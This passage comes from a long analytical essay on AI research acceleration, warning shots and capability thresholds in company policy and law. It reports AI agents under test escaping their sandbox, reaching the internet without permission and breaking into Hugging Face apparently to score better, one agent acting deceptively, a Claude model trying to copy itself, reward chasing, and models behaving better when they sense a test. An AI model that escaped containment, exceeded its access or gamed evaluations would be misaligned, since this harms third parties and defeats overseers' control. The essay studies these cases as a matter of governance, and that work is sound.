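In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) uses the new evidence to revise his view of each stage of the loop. Better AI now seems to supply much more research labour than he had expected. He changed his view only slightly on how far labour can substitute for computing power. A doubled pace rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage of chips could still slow progress later, and some new algorithms may work only at a larger scale of training. He also became slightly more optimistic about how much progress a given amount of research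 brings.

Davidson moved strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards. That seems about right, since AI could do all of the research while $f$ stayed above 1.

### A late gain from reinforcement learning

The acceleration at Anthropic may have had little to do with AI doing research. If each company sped up only once, as nostalgebraist argues, then in late 2025 Anthropic got the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got in 2024. Nobody credited OpenAI's gain to coding agents, because coding agents weren't good enough in 2024. If AI's help had doubled the pace again on top of reinforcement learning, one might expect some company to be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but none is.

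Part of this fits METR's account, which gives factors other than AI a large role in late 2025. Anthropic also attributed the gains it could identify in the first Mythos model to human research. But METR claims that AI was sustaining the faster pace a year later.

Another proposal is that Mythos was a one-off jump and the pace never changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could support this, but the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models don't. Those scores are stronger evidence against a single jump than against nostalgebraist's explanation, which also includes a lasting change in pace.

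Gains from reinforcement learning should eventually run out, because a company can raise reinforcement learning's share of training compute from 5% to 50% but can't raise it tenfold again. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Progress hadn't slowed by November 2026, which is weak evidence that AI is helping to speed it up, though the forecast also covers 2027.

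The two explanations can also both be right, because reinforcement learning made models good at programming, and models that are good at programming speed up research. They lead to different predictions about whether the faster pace will last once reinforcement learning stops growing as a share of training.

### Measurements that would tell them apart

Pretraining offers the cleanest test, because reinforcement learning barely changes the loss. The computing power needed to reach a given loss should fall faster than it used to if AI is speeding up research generally, but not if reinforcement learning explains all of the faster progress. Anthropic's loss appears to have fallen faster in 2026, which is some evidence that AI is helping, but larger training runs or new hardware could also have caused this. Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing its estimates of algorithmic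 progress, which METR saw but could not describe.

Timing would also help distinguish the two explanations. If AI's help is raising the pace, the pace should rise some months after staff get a much better model, whereas under the other explanation it should follow spending on reinforcement learning. METR collected the dates on which most of Anthropic's staff got access to each model. The delay between access and a faster pace is uncertain, and dprkay guesses that it is three to six months longer for pretraining than for later stages of training.

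Nostalgebraist would struggle to explain a second acceleration at OpenAI, since OpenAI has already had its gain from reinforcement learning. The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss might be such an acceleration, but ECI shows no matching break. Google DeepMind's steady index also fits his account better than METR's.

A company could also run an experiment in which it randomly keeps some teams on last year's model for a few months, gives every team the same number of chips, and compares how much each team's work improves the next model. This would be expensive, and managers would probably object, but it would measure the gain to research itself, which neither a count of code nor METR's eight-hour task can do.

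None of these tests alone would show whether each doubling is taking less time than the last, which would require the pace to keep rising. Anthropic has recently gained about 29 points a year on AECI. If each further 29 points took 0.8 times as long as the previous 29, Anthropic would gain about 38 points over the next year instead of 29. After six months the difference would be under four points, and single scores are uncertain by about two points.

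The latest result shows no further bend in the trend. Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* on 4 December that an internal Anthropic model had scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public model. The 6.9-point gap equals about three months of progress at the recent rate, and a commenter calculated that the new score was on trend.

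## Warning shots and preparation

AI could become much more capable before benchmark scores clearly showed that its doubling time was getting shorter. Many people therefore expect to learn of the danger from a "warning shot", a harmful or alarming AI incident that falls short of catastrophe but could prompt people to act. Whether a warning shot comes and whether anyone heeds it depend partly on how AI progresses and partly on how people react to near misses.

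### Smoke, practice and habit

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that no event before AGI will make people agree that it is close. He starts from a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky points out that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. People leave when they hear an alarm because they know everyone else has heard it too, so nobody risks looking foolish.

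Yudkowsky expects AI progress to produce only ambiguous warning signs. When a machine masters something difficult, experts can always conclude that the task was easier than they thought, as many did after Deep Blue won at chess. Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how soon it will arrive. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. These cases are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty. But he argues that not knowing how to build something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty.

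*Will there be warning shots?*, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI able to defeat humanity wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first. Any warning would have to come from a weaker system, and people might respond by fixing that system instead of stopping work on stronger ones. This follows from the "first critical try" argument. The prediction would be wrong if an incident led the main companies and governments to agree on limits to more capable AI.

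People who expect continuous progress think milder versions of a dangerous behaviour will appear first, in systems too weak to do lasting damage. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that jagged abilities and a slower takeoff make useful warnings more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* compares warning shots to air crashes, which are useful mainly because engineers can study a real failure in detail. A severe failure with no milder precedent would count against the expectation of useful warnings, as would a failure that recurred on a larger scale after developers had seen it.

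People might instead get used to frequent small incidents. Another commenter on the same essay quotes the writer Gwern, who had elsewhere called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so people can disagree about whether it was a narrow escape or proof that the danger was exaggerated. Gwern's example is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened its users in 2023 and soon became a joke. If this is the usual pattern, each incident of a given size should draw a weaker reaction than the last.

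### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and the damage was fairly small.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. By its own account, the company had already missed some warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was, so they had the affected system repaired and restarted the tests. Agents were back on the internet within days. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't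 monitoring those tests.

Smaller failures therefore came first, but OpenAI learned very little from them at that stage. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from disasters in other fields, uses the word "hazard" for a condition that can lead to harm but hasn't yet done so. The agents' behaviour in May was a hazard, and acting on it then would have taken much less effort than responding to a break-in.

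After the breach, OpenAI found that 93% of the test problems the agents had discussed among themselves came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. It now trains models to stop, or ask for clarification, when a task seems impossible. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The breach was not the only reason for these changes. OpenAI had also found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

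Anthropic and Meta both said afterwards that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Yet The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings for 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. Readers on LessWrong praised the investigators but objected to the terms. OpenAI limited the questions the investigators could answer, gave them no access to the main model involved and could redact what they wrote. It did let them return twice when the first data proved insufficient. They also had to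 rely on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to read the records, although GPT-5.6 agents had played a minor part in the attack. In one case the model's analysis failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. One reader wanted AI investigators to have the same access and independence as air crash investigators.

### How people reacted

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face incident was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that society might need AI development to slow down. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* finds his surprise odd, since Altman had read the literature on AI risk and such an incident was among the most predictable things in it. It suggests that most people accept an obvious problem only once it has started. That gives some hope for dangers that start small, but not for a superintelligence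 that would avoid giving warnings.

Many people dismissed the incident. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes replies that it was a marketing stunt, or that agents aren't worrying because they have no real intentions. Others were reassured by the limited damage. Astral Codex Ten compares this to judging a hurricane by the light rain from its first cloud. The comparison is fair if later AI will be stronger, and the capability curves give good reason to expect that.

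A week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Astral Codex Ten, one benefit of the statement is that everyone at these companies now knows that supporting a slowdown is acceptable to executives. This is close to what Yudkowsky says a fire alarm does, though this shared knowledge took a deliberate campaign to create and reached one industry rather than the public.

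State governments acted mainly against OpenAI. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced that 15 states were jointly demanding transparency from the company (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state claims OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but told the public about only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If that is true, it may help OpenAI in court, but it makes the incident more worrying.

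California wants court orders, repayments and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would come to

$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000$$

which is about what the METR inquiry cost OpenAI in computing, at list prices. The court could count violations differently, and orders about how OpenAI tests its models might cost it far more. But the lawsuit rests on consumer protection and public nuisance law, and neither it nor the states' joint demand sets a limit on how capable the next model may be.

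So far, Yudkowsky's prediction has held up fairly well for governments and less well for people inside AI companies. The idea that people get used to incidents explains what happened at OpenAI in May better than it explains what happened in public after July. A Claude model's attempt to copy itself in 2025 drew much less reaction than the July attack, but it happened in a controlled test, whereas the agents in July attacked a real company. The next break-in of similar size will be a better test of whether people have got used to such incidents.

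### When accidents lead to rules

Other industries have often changed their rules after disasters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, gives several examples. After a medicine containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, drug makers needed approval before selling a new drug. The thalidomide tragedy of 1957 to 1961 led to a requirement that drug makers show their drugs work. Aviation standards rose considerably after accidents such as the 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon.

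Disasters don't always have this effect. COVID-19 killed millions, and nobody has ruled out a laboratory leak, yet Yudkowsky and Soares point out that research to make viruses more dangerous continued largely as before. They also mention the American invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks, which came mainly from Afghanistan. Some officials had already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. In a crisis, politicians often adopt plans that already exist. Both of the drug laws grew out of bills that reformers had already put before Congress. The law passed after thalidomide required proof that drugs work, even though thalidomide's problem was that it caused birth defects.

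*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions for a warning shot to produce effective action. The event has to happen, and it has to happen early enough to matter. It must be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI and want less of it as a result, and a workable policy has to be available. A pandemic that someone created with AI's help might fail the blame condition badly, because investigators may never establish where the disease came from. The pandemic could also increase demand for AI to develop vaccines.

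Blame for the Hugging Face incident was clear because OpenAI confessed. The incident was less effective at making people want less AI, and one response to this attack by AI was a campaign for wider access to AI. Platformer reports that Nvidia soon launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open AI security tools. Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model to analyse the attack because the leading American models refused to help.

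If each of the eight conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, all eight would hold only 17% of the time. But they aren't independent, because a shocking event also makes people look harder for someone to blame and a policy to adopt. The essay also allows that several smaller events can together achieve what no single one does.

A disaster may not be necessary either. *Warning shots*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, gives the example of nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 with support from aviation industry leaders, who thought safety rules would help them sell flights. But AI researchers can't yet calculate what a future model would do the way physicists could for a bomb.

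### Dates and curves as guides

A date for AGI can encourage people to put off work that they should start now. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers see an alien fleet that will arrive in thirty years. Nobody would conclude that they could do nothing for twenty-nine years. Someone who really meant to start later would have a schedule of what to start when.

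A forecast with a near date can cause the opposite mistake. People who are sure that everything will be decided in 2027 may drop work that takes five years, such as negotiating a treaty or training new researchers. If nothing decisive happens that year, people who took the forecast seriously may also ignore the next one.

A curve is more useful for planning because it shows how much AI will improve while people prepare. If preparation takes $L$ months and ability doubles every $d$ months, ability will multiply by

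$$2^{L/d}$$

in that time. Suppose a government needs two years to set up a working inspection system. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the time horizon of the best models would grow about 11-fold in the meantime. At the more recent 3.6 months it would grow about 100-fold. To leave enough time, a warning would have to come from a system that much weaker than the dangerous one. Faster progress therefore requires people to act on failures by weaker systems, which are the ones they find easiest to laugh off.

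A smooth curve can also be falsely reassuring. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of bacteria that double every hour in a dish. They may take a day or two to become visible, but then cover the dish within hours.

Even people who follow AI progress closely tend to underestimate it. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

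This is good evidence of a shared error, but it covers only one period. Most of the forecasts missed the same acceleration, so they shouldn't be counted as many independent failures. Scores on a single benchmark can also jump once models become reliable enough, which makes the gap between 32% and 94% look worse than an error in a broad index would.

Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* shows how hard it is to correct for this error. In January, her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March that seemed much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 could already solve 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure, a working week, was near the top of her January range and well below her new guess, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then. A planner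 would still have done better to prepare for the whole January range than to follow either of her central guesses.

Cotra also explains why the same curve might lead to an abrupt change. A one-hour programming task is hard to divide among several people, but a year-long project consists largely of shorter tasks. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because somebody has to divide up the work and keep the whole project in mind.

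### Preparing without knowing who is right

Some measures are worth having whether or not a clear warning comes. After the July incident, METR proposed that AI companies systematically record their agents' misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). If AI improves gradually, these investigations would help developers fix problems in each generation before the next. If people are getting used to incidents, the records would still show whether incidents were becoming more common or more serious. If the last step is abrupt, the small failures before it may be the only evidence anyone gets.

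Companies can also decide in advance what they will do when something goes wrong. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay observed that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. A rule like OpenAI's has a similar advantage, since nobody has to convince their colleagues that the danger is real before acting. The rule would have helped in May only if the company had also been monitoring the right tests.

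The tools that "Pacing the Frontier" asks for take longer to build. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the publication Transformer, thinks they should include a draft treaty that both the United States and China could accept, and technology that lets each check what the other is training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the underlying problem that a company slowing down alone could lose its place to a competitor. Verification would be useful for a short pause after an accident or for a permanent ban. If neither proved necessary, preparing these tools would have used some research money and diplomatic effort.

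People who expect no usable warning want more than the measures above. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt the development of more capable AI now, because waiting for better evidence could mean waiting too long. People who expect failures to come gradually reply that a halt would also stop researchers from learning how stronger systems go wrong. The measures above can't settle that disagreement, but verification technology should come early in either case, because building it gives governments the option to use it without committing them to do so.

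## Thresholds in company policies and law

To commit itself before a crisis, a government or company has to say what will make it act. Most have chosen a trigger, such as a specified ability, a test score or an amount of computing power. Because AI capability mostly rises gradually, the exact level is partly arbitrary, and a model just above it may differ very little from one just below. People still use legal limits, most of which are arbitrary in the same way.

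### Why rules draw lines

Most countries let people vote from the age of 18, even though people mature gradually. Testing each teenager's judgment would be slow, and whoever ran the test could abuse it.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed this kind of choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers settle what it means before anyone drives, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court settles what it means afterwards. Rules take more work to write, since somebody has to choose the right number, but they are easier to apply and obey. That extra work is most worthwhile where the same situation comes up often, as it does on a road.

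Advanced AI doesn't fit that description well. A handful of companies train the most capable models, each generation differs from the last, and a numerical threshold that takes two years to negotiate may be out of date by the time it applies. On Kaplow's reasoning, this favours a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care. But courts usually apply a standard after harm has occurred, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. Until then, each company decides what is reasonable while under commercial pressure.

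Clear thresholds also help people who distrust each other reach an agreement. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two of them couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person could expect the other to think of noon, even though it is no better than 11.40 as a meeting time. Schelling called such solutions focal points, and used them to explain why armies that limit a war tend to settle on "no gas" instead of "some gas". Two AI companies that agree to slow down "somewhat" will each suspect the other of slowing down less. An agreement to train nothing with more than 10²⁶ operations makes clear what counts as a violation.

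A focal point can be in the wrong place, though, and people change their behaviour to stay on the convenient side of it. French firms take on many legal duties when they reach 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that an unusually large number of firms stay just below that size.

### Capability levels in company frameworks

Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body these companies set up, explains that developers specify dangerous capabilities in advance and tie test results to decisions about building or releasing a model. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies signed commitments of this kind. Open Philanthropy points out that people with very different forecasts can support them, because nothing happens until a model reaches the stated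 level. Someone who thinks that level is thirty years away gives up little by agreeing.

OpenAI's framework, which it rewrote in April 2025, has two levels. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases the model. A model at the "Critical" level could help experts develop dangerous new threats, and OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. Anthropic's levels for biological and chemical weapons similarly distinguish between known and novel ones.

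OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is unusual because one version of it is defined by a rate of progress. A model reaches it if AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which would be well short of that. Waiting three months to confirm a fivefold speedup would allow fifteen months' worth of progress at the old pace. OpenAI partly addresses this with an earlier sign that would be enough on its own, a research agent better than human scientists.

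Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets an alert some way below each one, much as a river's action stage is set below its flood stage. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for helping with cyberattacks, but the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

### Six months of doubt

Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards once its models pass 200 on some index. The best score rises by 20 points a year, and tests can measure it to within 5 points either way. When a model tests at 195, its true score might already be 200. Only when a later model tests at 205 can the company be sure that it has crossed the line. In general, if the error is $e$ points either way and the index rises by $g$ points a year,

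$$\text{years of doubt} = \frac{2e}{g} = \frac{2 \times 5}{20} = 0.5$$

Nobody can tell for about six months whether the threshold has been crossed. A company that releases a model every six weeks would make about four releases in that time. If progress were twice as fast, the uncertainty would last only three months, but the models would still improve by ten points in that time. Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. If the measurement error grew to 10 points, the uncertainty would last a year at the original rate of progress.

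The company can decide beforehand whether to act as soon as it can't rule out a crossing, which may put safeguards in place up to six months early, or to wait for proof, which may put them in place up to six months late. To have the safeguards ready in time, it also has to allow for building them. If that takes three months, work has to start when the measurement reaches 190, which leaves 5 points for measurement error and 5 for progress during those months.

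When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model. It hadn't established that Opus 4 could give such help, but it could no longer rule it out, so it applied the safeguards. These included filters against dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model.

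In one of the tests, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models reports that those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, each give or take 13 percentage points. These scores imply that Opus 4 made people about 2.5 times as successful, but if the errors ran in opposite directions, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. A policy with its threshold at 2 or at 4 would have been equally hard to apply, because both fall within that range.

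Acting early was sensible because the safeguards were a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected would do a thousand times as much harm as protecting a harmless one, a company should act once the chance that its model has crossed the threshold passes about 0.1%. This reasoning is much harder to follow when the policy calls for a halt in training, because the company could lose its place in the market. It will then want far better evidence, which may not emerge for months if progress is gradual.

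By November 2026, the doubt had moved from the threshold for help with known weapons to the higher one for novel weapons. Anthropic already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having crossed the lower threshold, and it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in capability beforehand. The higher threshold is also harder to test. The Frontier Model Forum describes simulations that compare how often novices succeed at a core sequence of steps with and without a model. A test for novel weapons would need experts, who are scarce, and there is no known sequence of steps to check their work against.

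Testers can get closer to the upper limit of a model's dangerous capabilities by trying to make it as dangerous as possible. Before releasing an open model in 2025, OpenAI trained it further for biological and cyber tasks, as an attacker might. *gpt-oss* reports that OpenAI's safety advisory group still found it short of High capability. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and concluded that it wouldn't, because on most tests some existing open model came close. That comparison is reasonable for one release, but relying on it every time is dangerous, because a long series of models, each only slightly better than the last, can pass any level without any single release appearing to matter.

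The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that companies justify releases partly with tests that put an upper limit on a model's abilities, and that the tests can no longer do this. A model that passes almost every test of a skill might be slightly or far more capable than the hardest question requires. The essay suggests using unsolved problems instead. These are much harder to outgrow, but a model that can't prove a famous conjecture might still help someone make a weapon.

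Some dangers fall outside every company's thresholds. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company stopped limited internal use of a long-running model in response to failures that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored some access. It had not committed in advance to stop for these failures, but did so because its staff were watching the model in use.

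### Counting operations

Legislators have mostly avoided judging ability and have used the amount of computation in training instead. Developers can estimate it before they start, using the rule of thumb

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable numbers the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training text. A model with a trillion such numbers, trained on 17 trillion tokens, needs about 10²⁶ operations. Reinforcement learning adds to the total and follows no equally simple rule.

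The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The threshold mainly determines which models get attention first, since a developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

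California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute and puts the heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents, on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the July 2025 announcement from the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, presents the bill as a transparency requirement for the largest companies. A company that crosses the threshold can keep training as long as it discloses more about its work. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

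A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations now fits the most capable models badly. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than that to train, and many took far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that California and New York both use 10²⁶, and reports that Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in one training run, even if it made no effort to slow down. Better algorithms make this possible. Companies still need enormous amounts of computing power, but they use much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

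Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for the legal threshold for large developers to fall to 10²⁵. How long that would help depends on how quickly algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability shrinks by a factor of $k$ each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for

$$\frac{\log 10}{\log k} \text{ years}$$

of progress. That is about two years if $k$ is 3, and one year if $k$ is 10. A lower line also brings in more models that nobody needs to worry about, though the revenue condition would spare small developers.

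California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the state's definition. An annual review is roughly the right frequency if a tenfold cut lasts only a year or two. The review would work better if the department could change the number instead of asking legislators to do so. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in applying the law to influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

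### The AGI clause

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once contained a well-known threshold, the arrival of AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. The exclusion was meant to stop an investor from owning something so powerful. The arrangement also gave OpenAI a financial reason to say that AGI had arrived and Microsoft a reason to deny it.

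Over the next seven years the two companies replaced the idea with terms that are easier to apply. In December 2024 The Information reported that they had agreed to define AGI as AI able to earn about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that came after AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 they removed that condition, so the payments now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of what OpenAI's technology can do.

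So the clause ended up as a calendar date, because a contract worth billions of dollars needs a condition that both sides will recognise when it happens, and AGI wasn't one. Altman had already said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", and that two people would probably disagree even about the year. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes him alongside the computer scientist Pei Wang, who calls a regulation that fits every definition of AGI "simply impossible".

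### Limits based on perplexity

Pachocki said in September that no laboratory understood alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In November he suggested that the standards could use perplexity as a shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

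Each company would adopt "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Loss is useful for this because it is a single number that covers a very broad range of abilities, and models don't max it out as they do ordinary benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they could stop before making the finished model.

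In a 30 November essay, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable AI may be relative to people, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

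Choosing a common limit is hard because the companies measure loss on different text and in different units. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 by Anthropic's measure can't be compared directly with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 by OpenAI's. Schelling's armies could agree on "no gas" because both sides knew what gas was. To agree on "no loss below 0.70", AI companies would first need a shared set of text that none of them has trained on and a common way to measure loss on it. Each company could instead have its own limit, but competitors would then have to trust one another's conversions.

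Kaplan welcomed the release of the data and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had the same loss of 0.279, while their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) explains that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, before the more capable o3. A safety limit needs to show that a model is weak, and a high loss can't show that, even though a low loss is good evidence that a model is strong.

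A company could also make its loss look worse on purpose. It could change how training slows down near the end, train partly towards a different goal, or let the format of the test text drift from what the model was trained on. This doesn't have to hurt the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss, so a bad figure would do the company almost no harm. To get a bad score on a capability index, it would have to weaken its product or lie. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

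Kaplan's third objection is that a limit would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to chase scores. He compares four models that went through the same later training:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behaviour in automated audits (lower is better) |
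|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores fall by 16% from the smallest model to the largest. Kaplan accepts that this is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. But OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to check. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also improves the monitors.

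Even a limit that companies obeyed honestly would only slow progress. Ivanov estimates from the models he studied that it could at most halve the pace, with a range from 35% to 75% of the original speed. He isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies, especially if a limit led them to put everything into later training. Halving the pace would still greatly help someone who needs two years to build an inspection system. The limit also compares well with those in force. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute", since a large part of recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

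Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover the gap left by reinforcement learning, though that gap was not quite as large as his first objection implies, because Pachocki's limits would also use other measurements. But Kaplan doesn't give levels for his measures either, and combining them raises a new problem. If crossing any one of three thresholds stops a company, and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, there is a 27% chance of at least one false alarm. If a company has to stop only when it crosses all three, it can continue by keeping one measure below its threshold. Capability scores are also easier to manipulate than he suggests, because a company can put less effort into testing its model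 than customers will later put into using it.

### Rules without a single line

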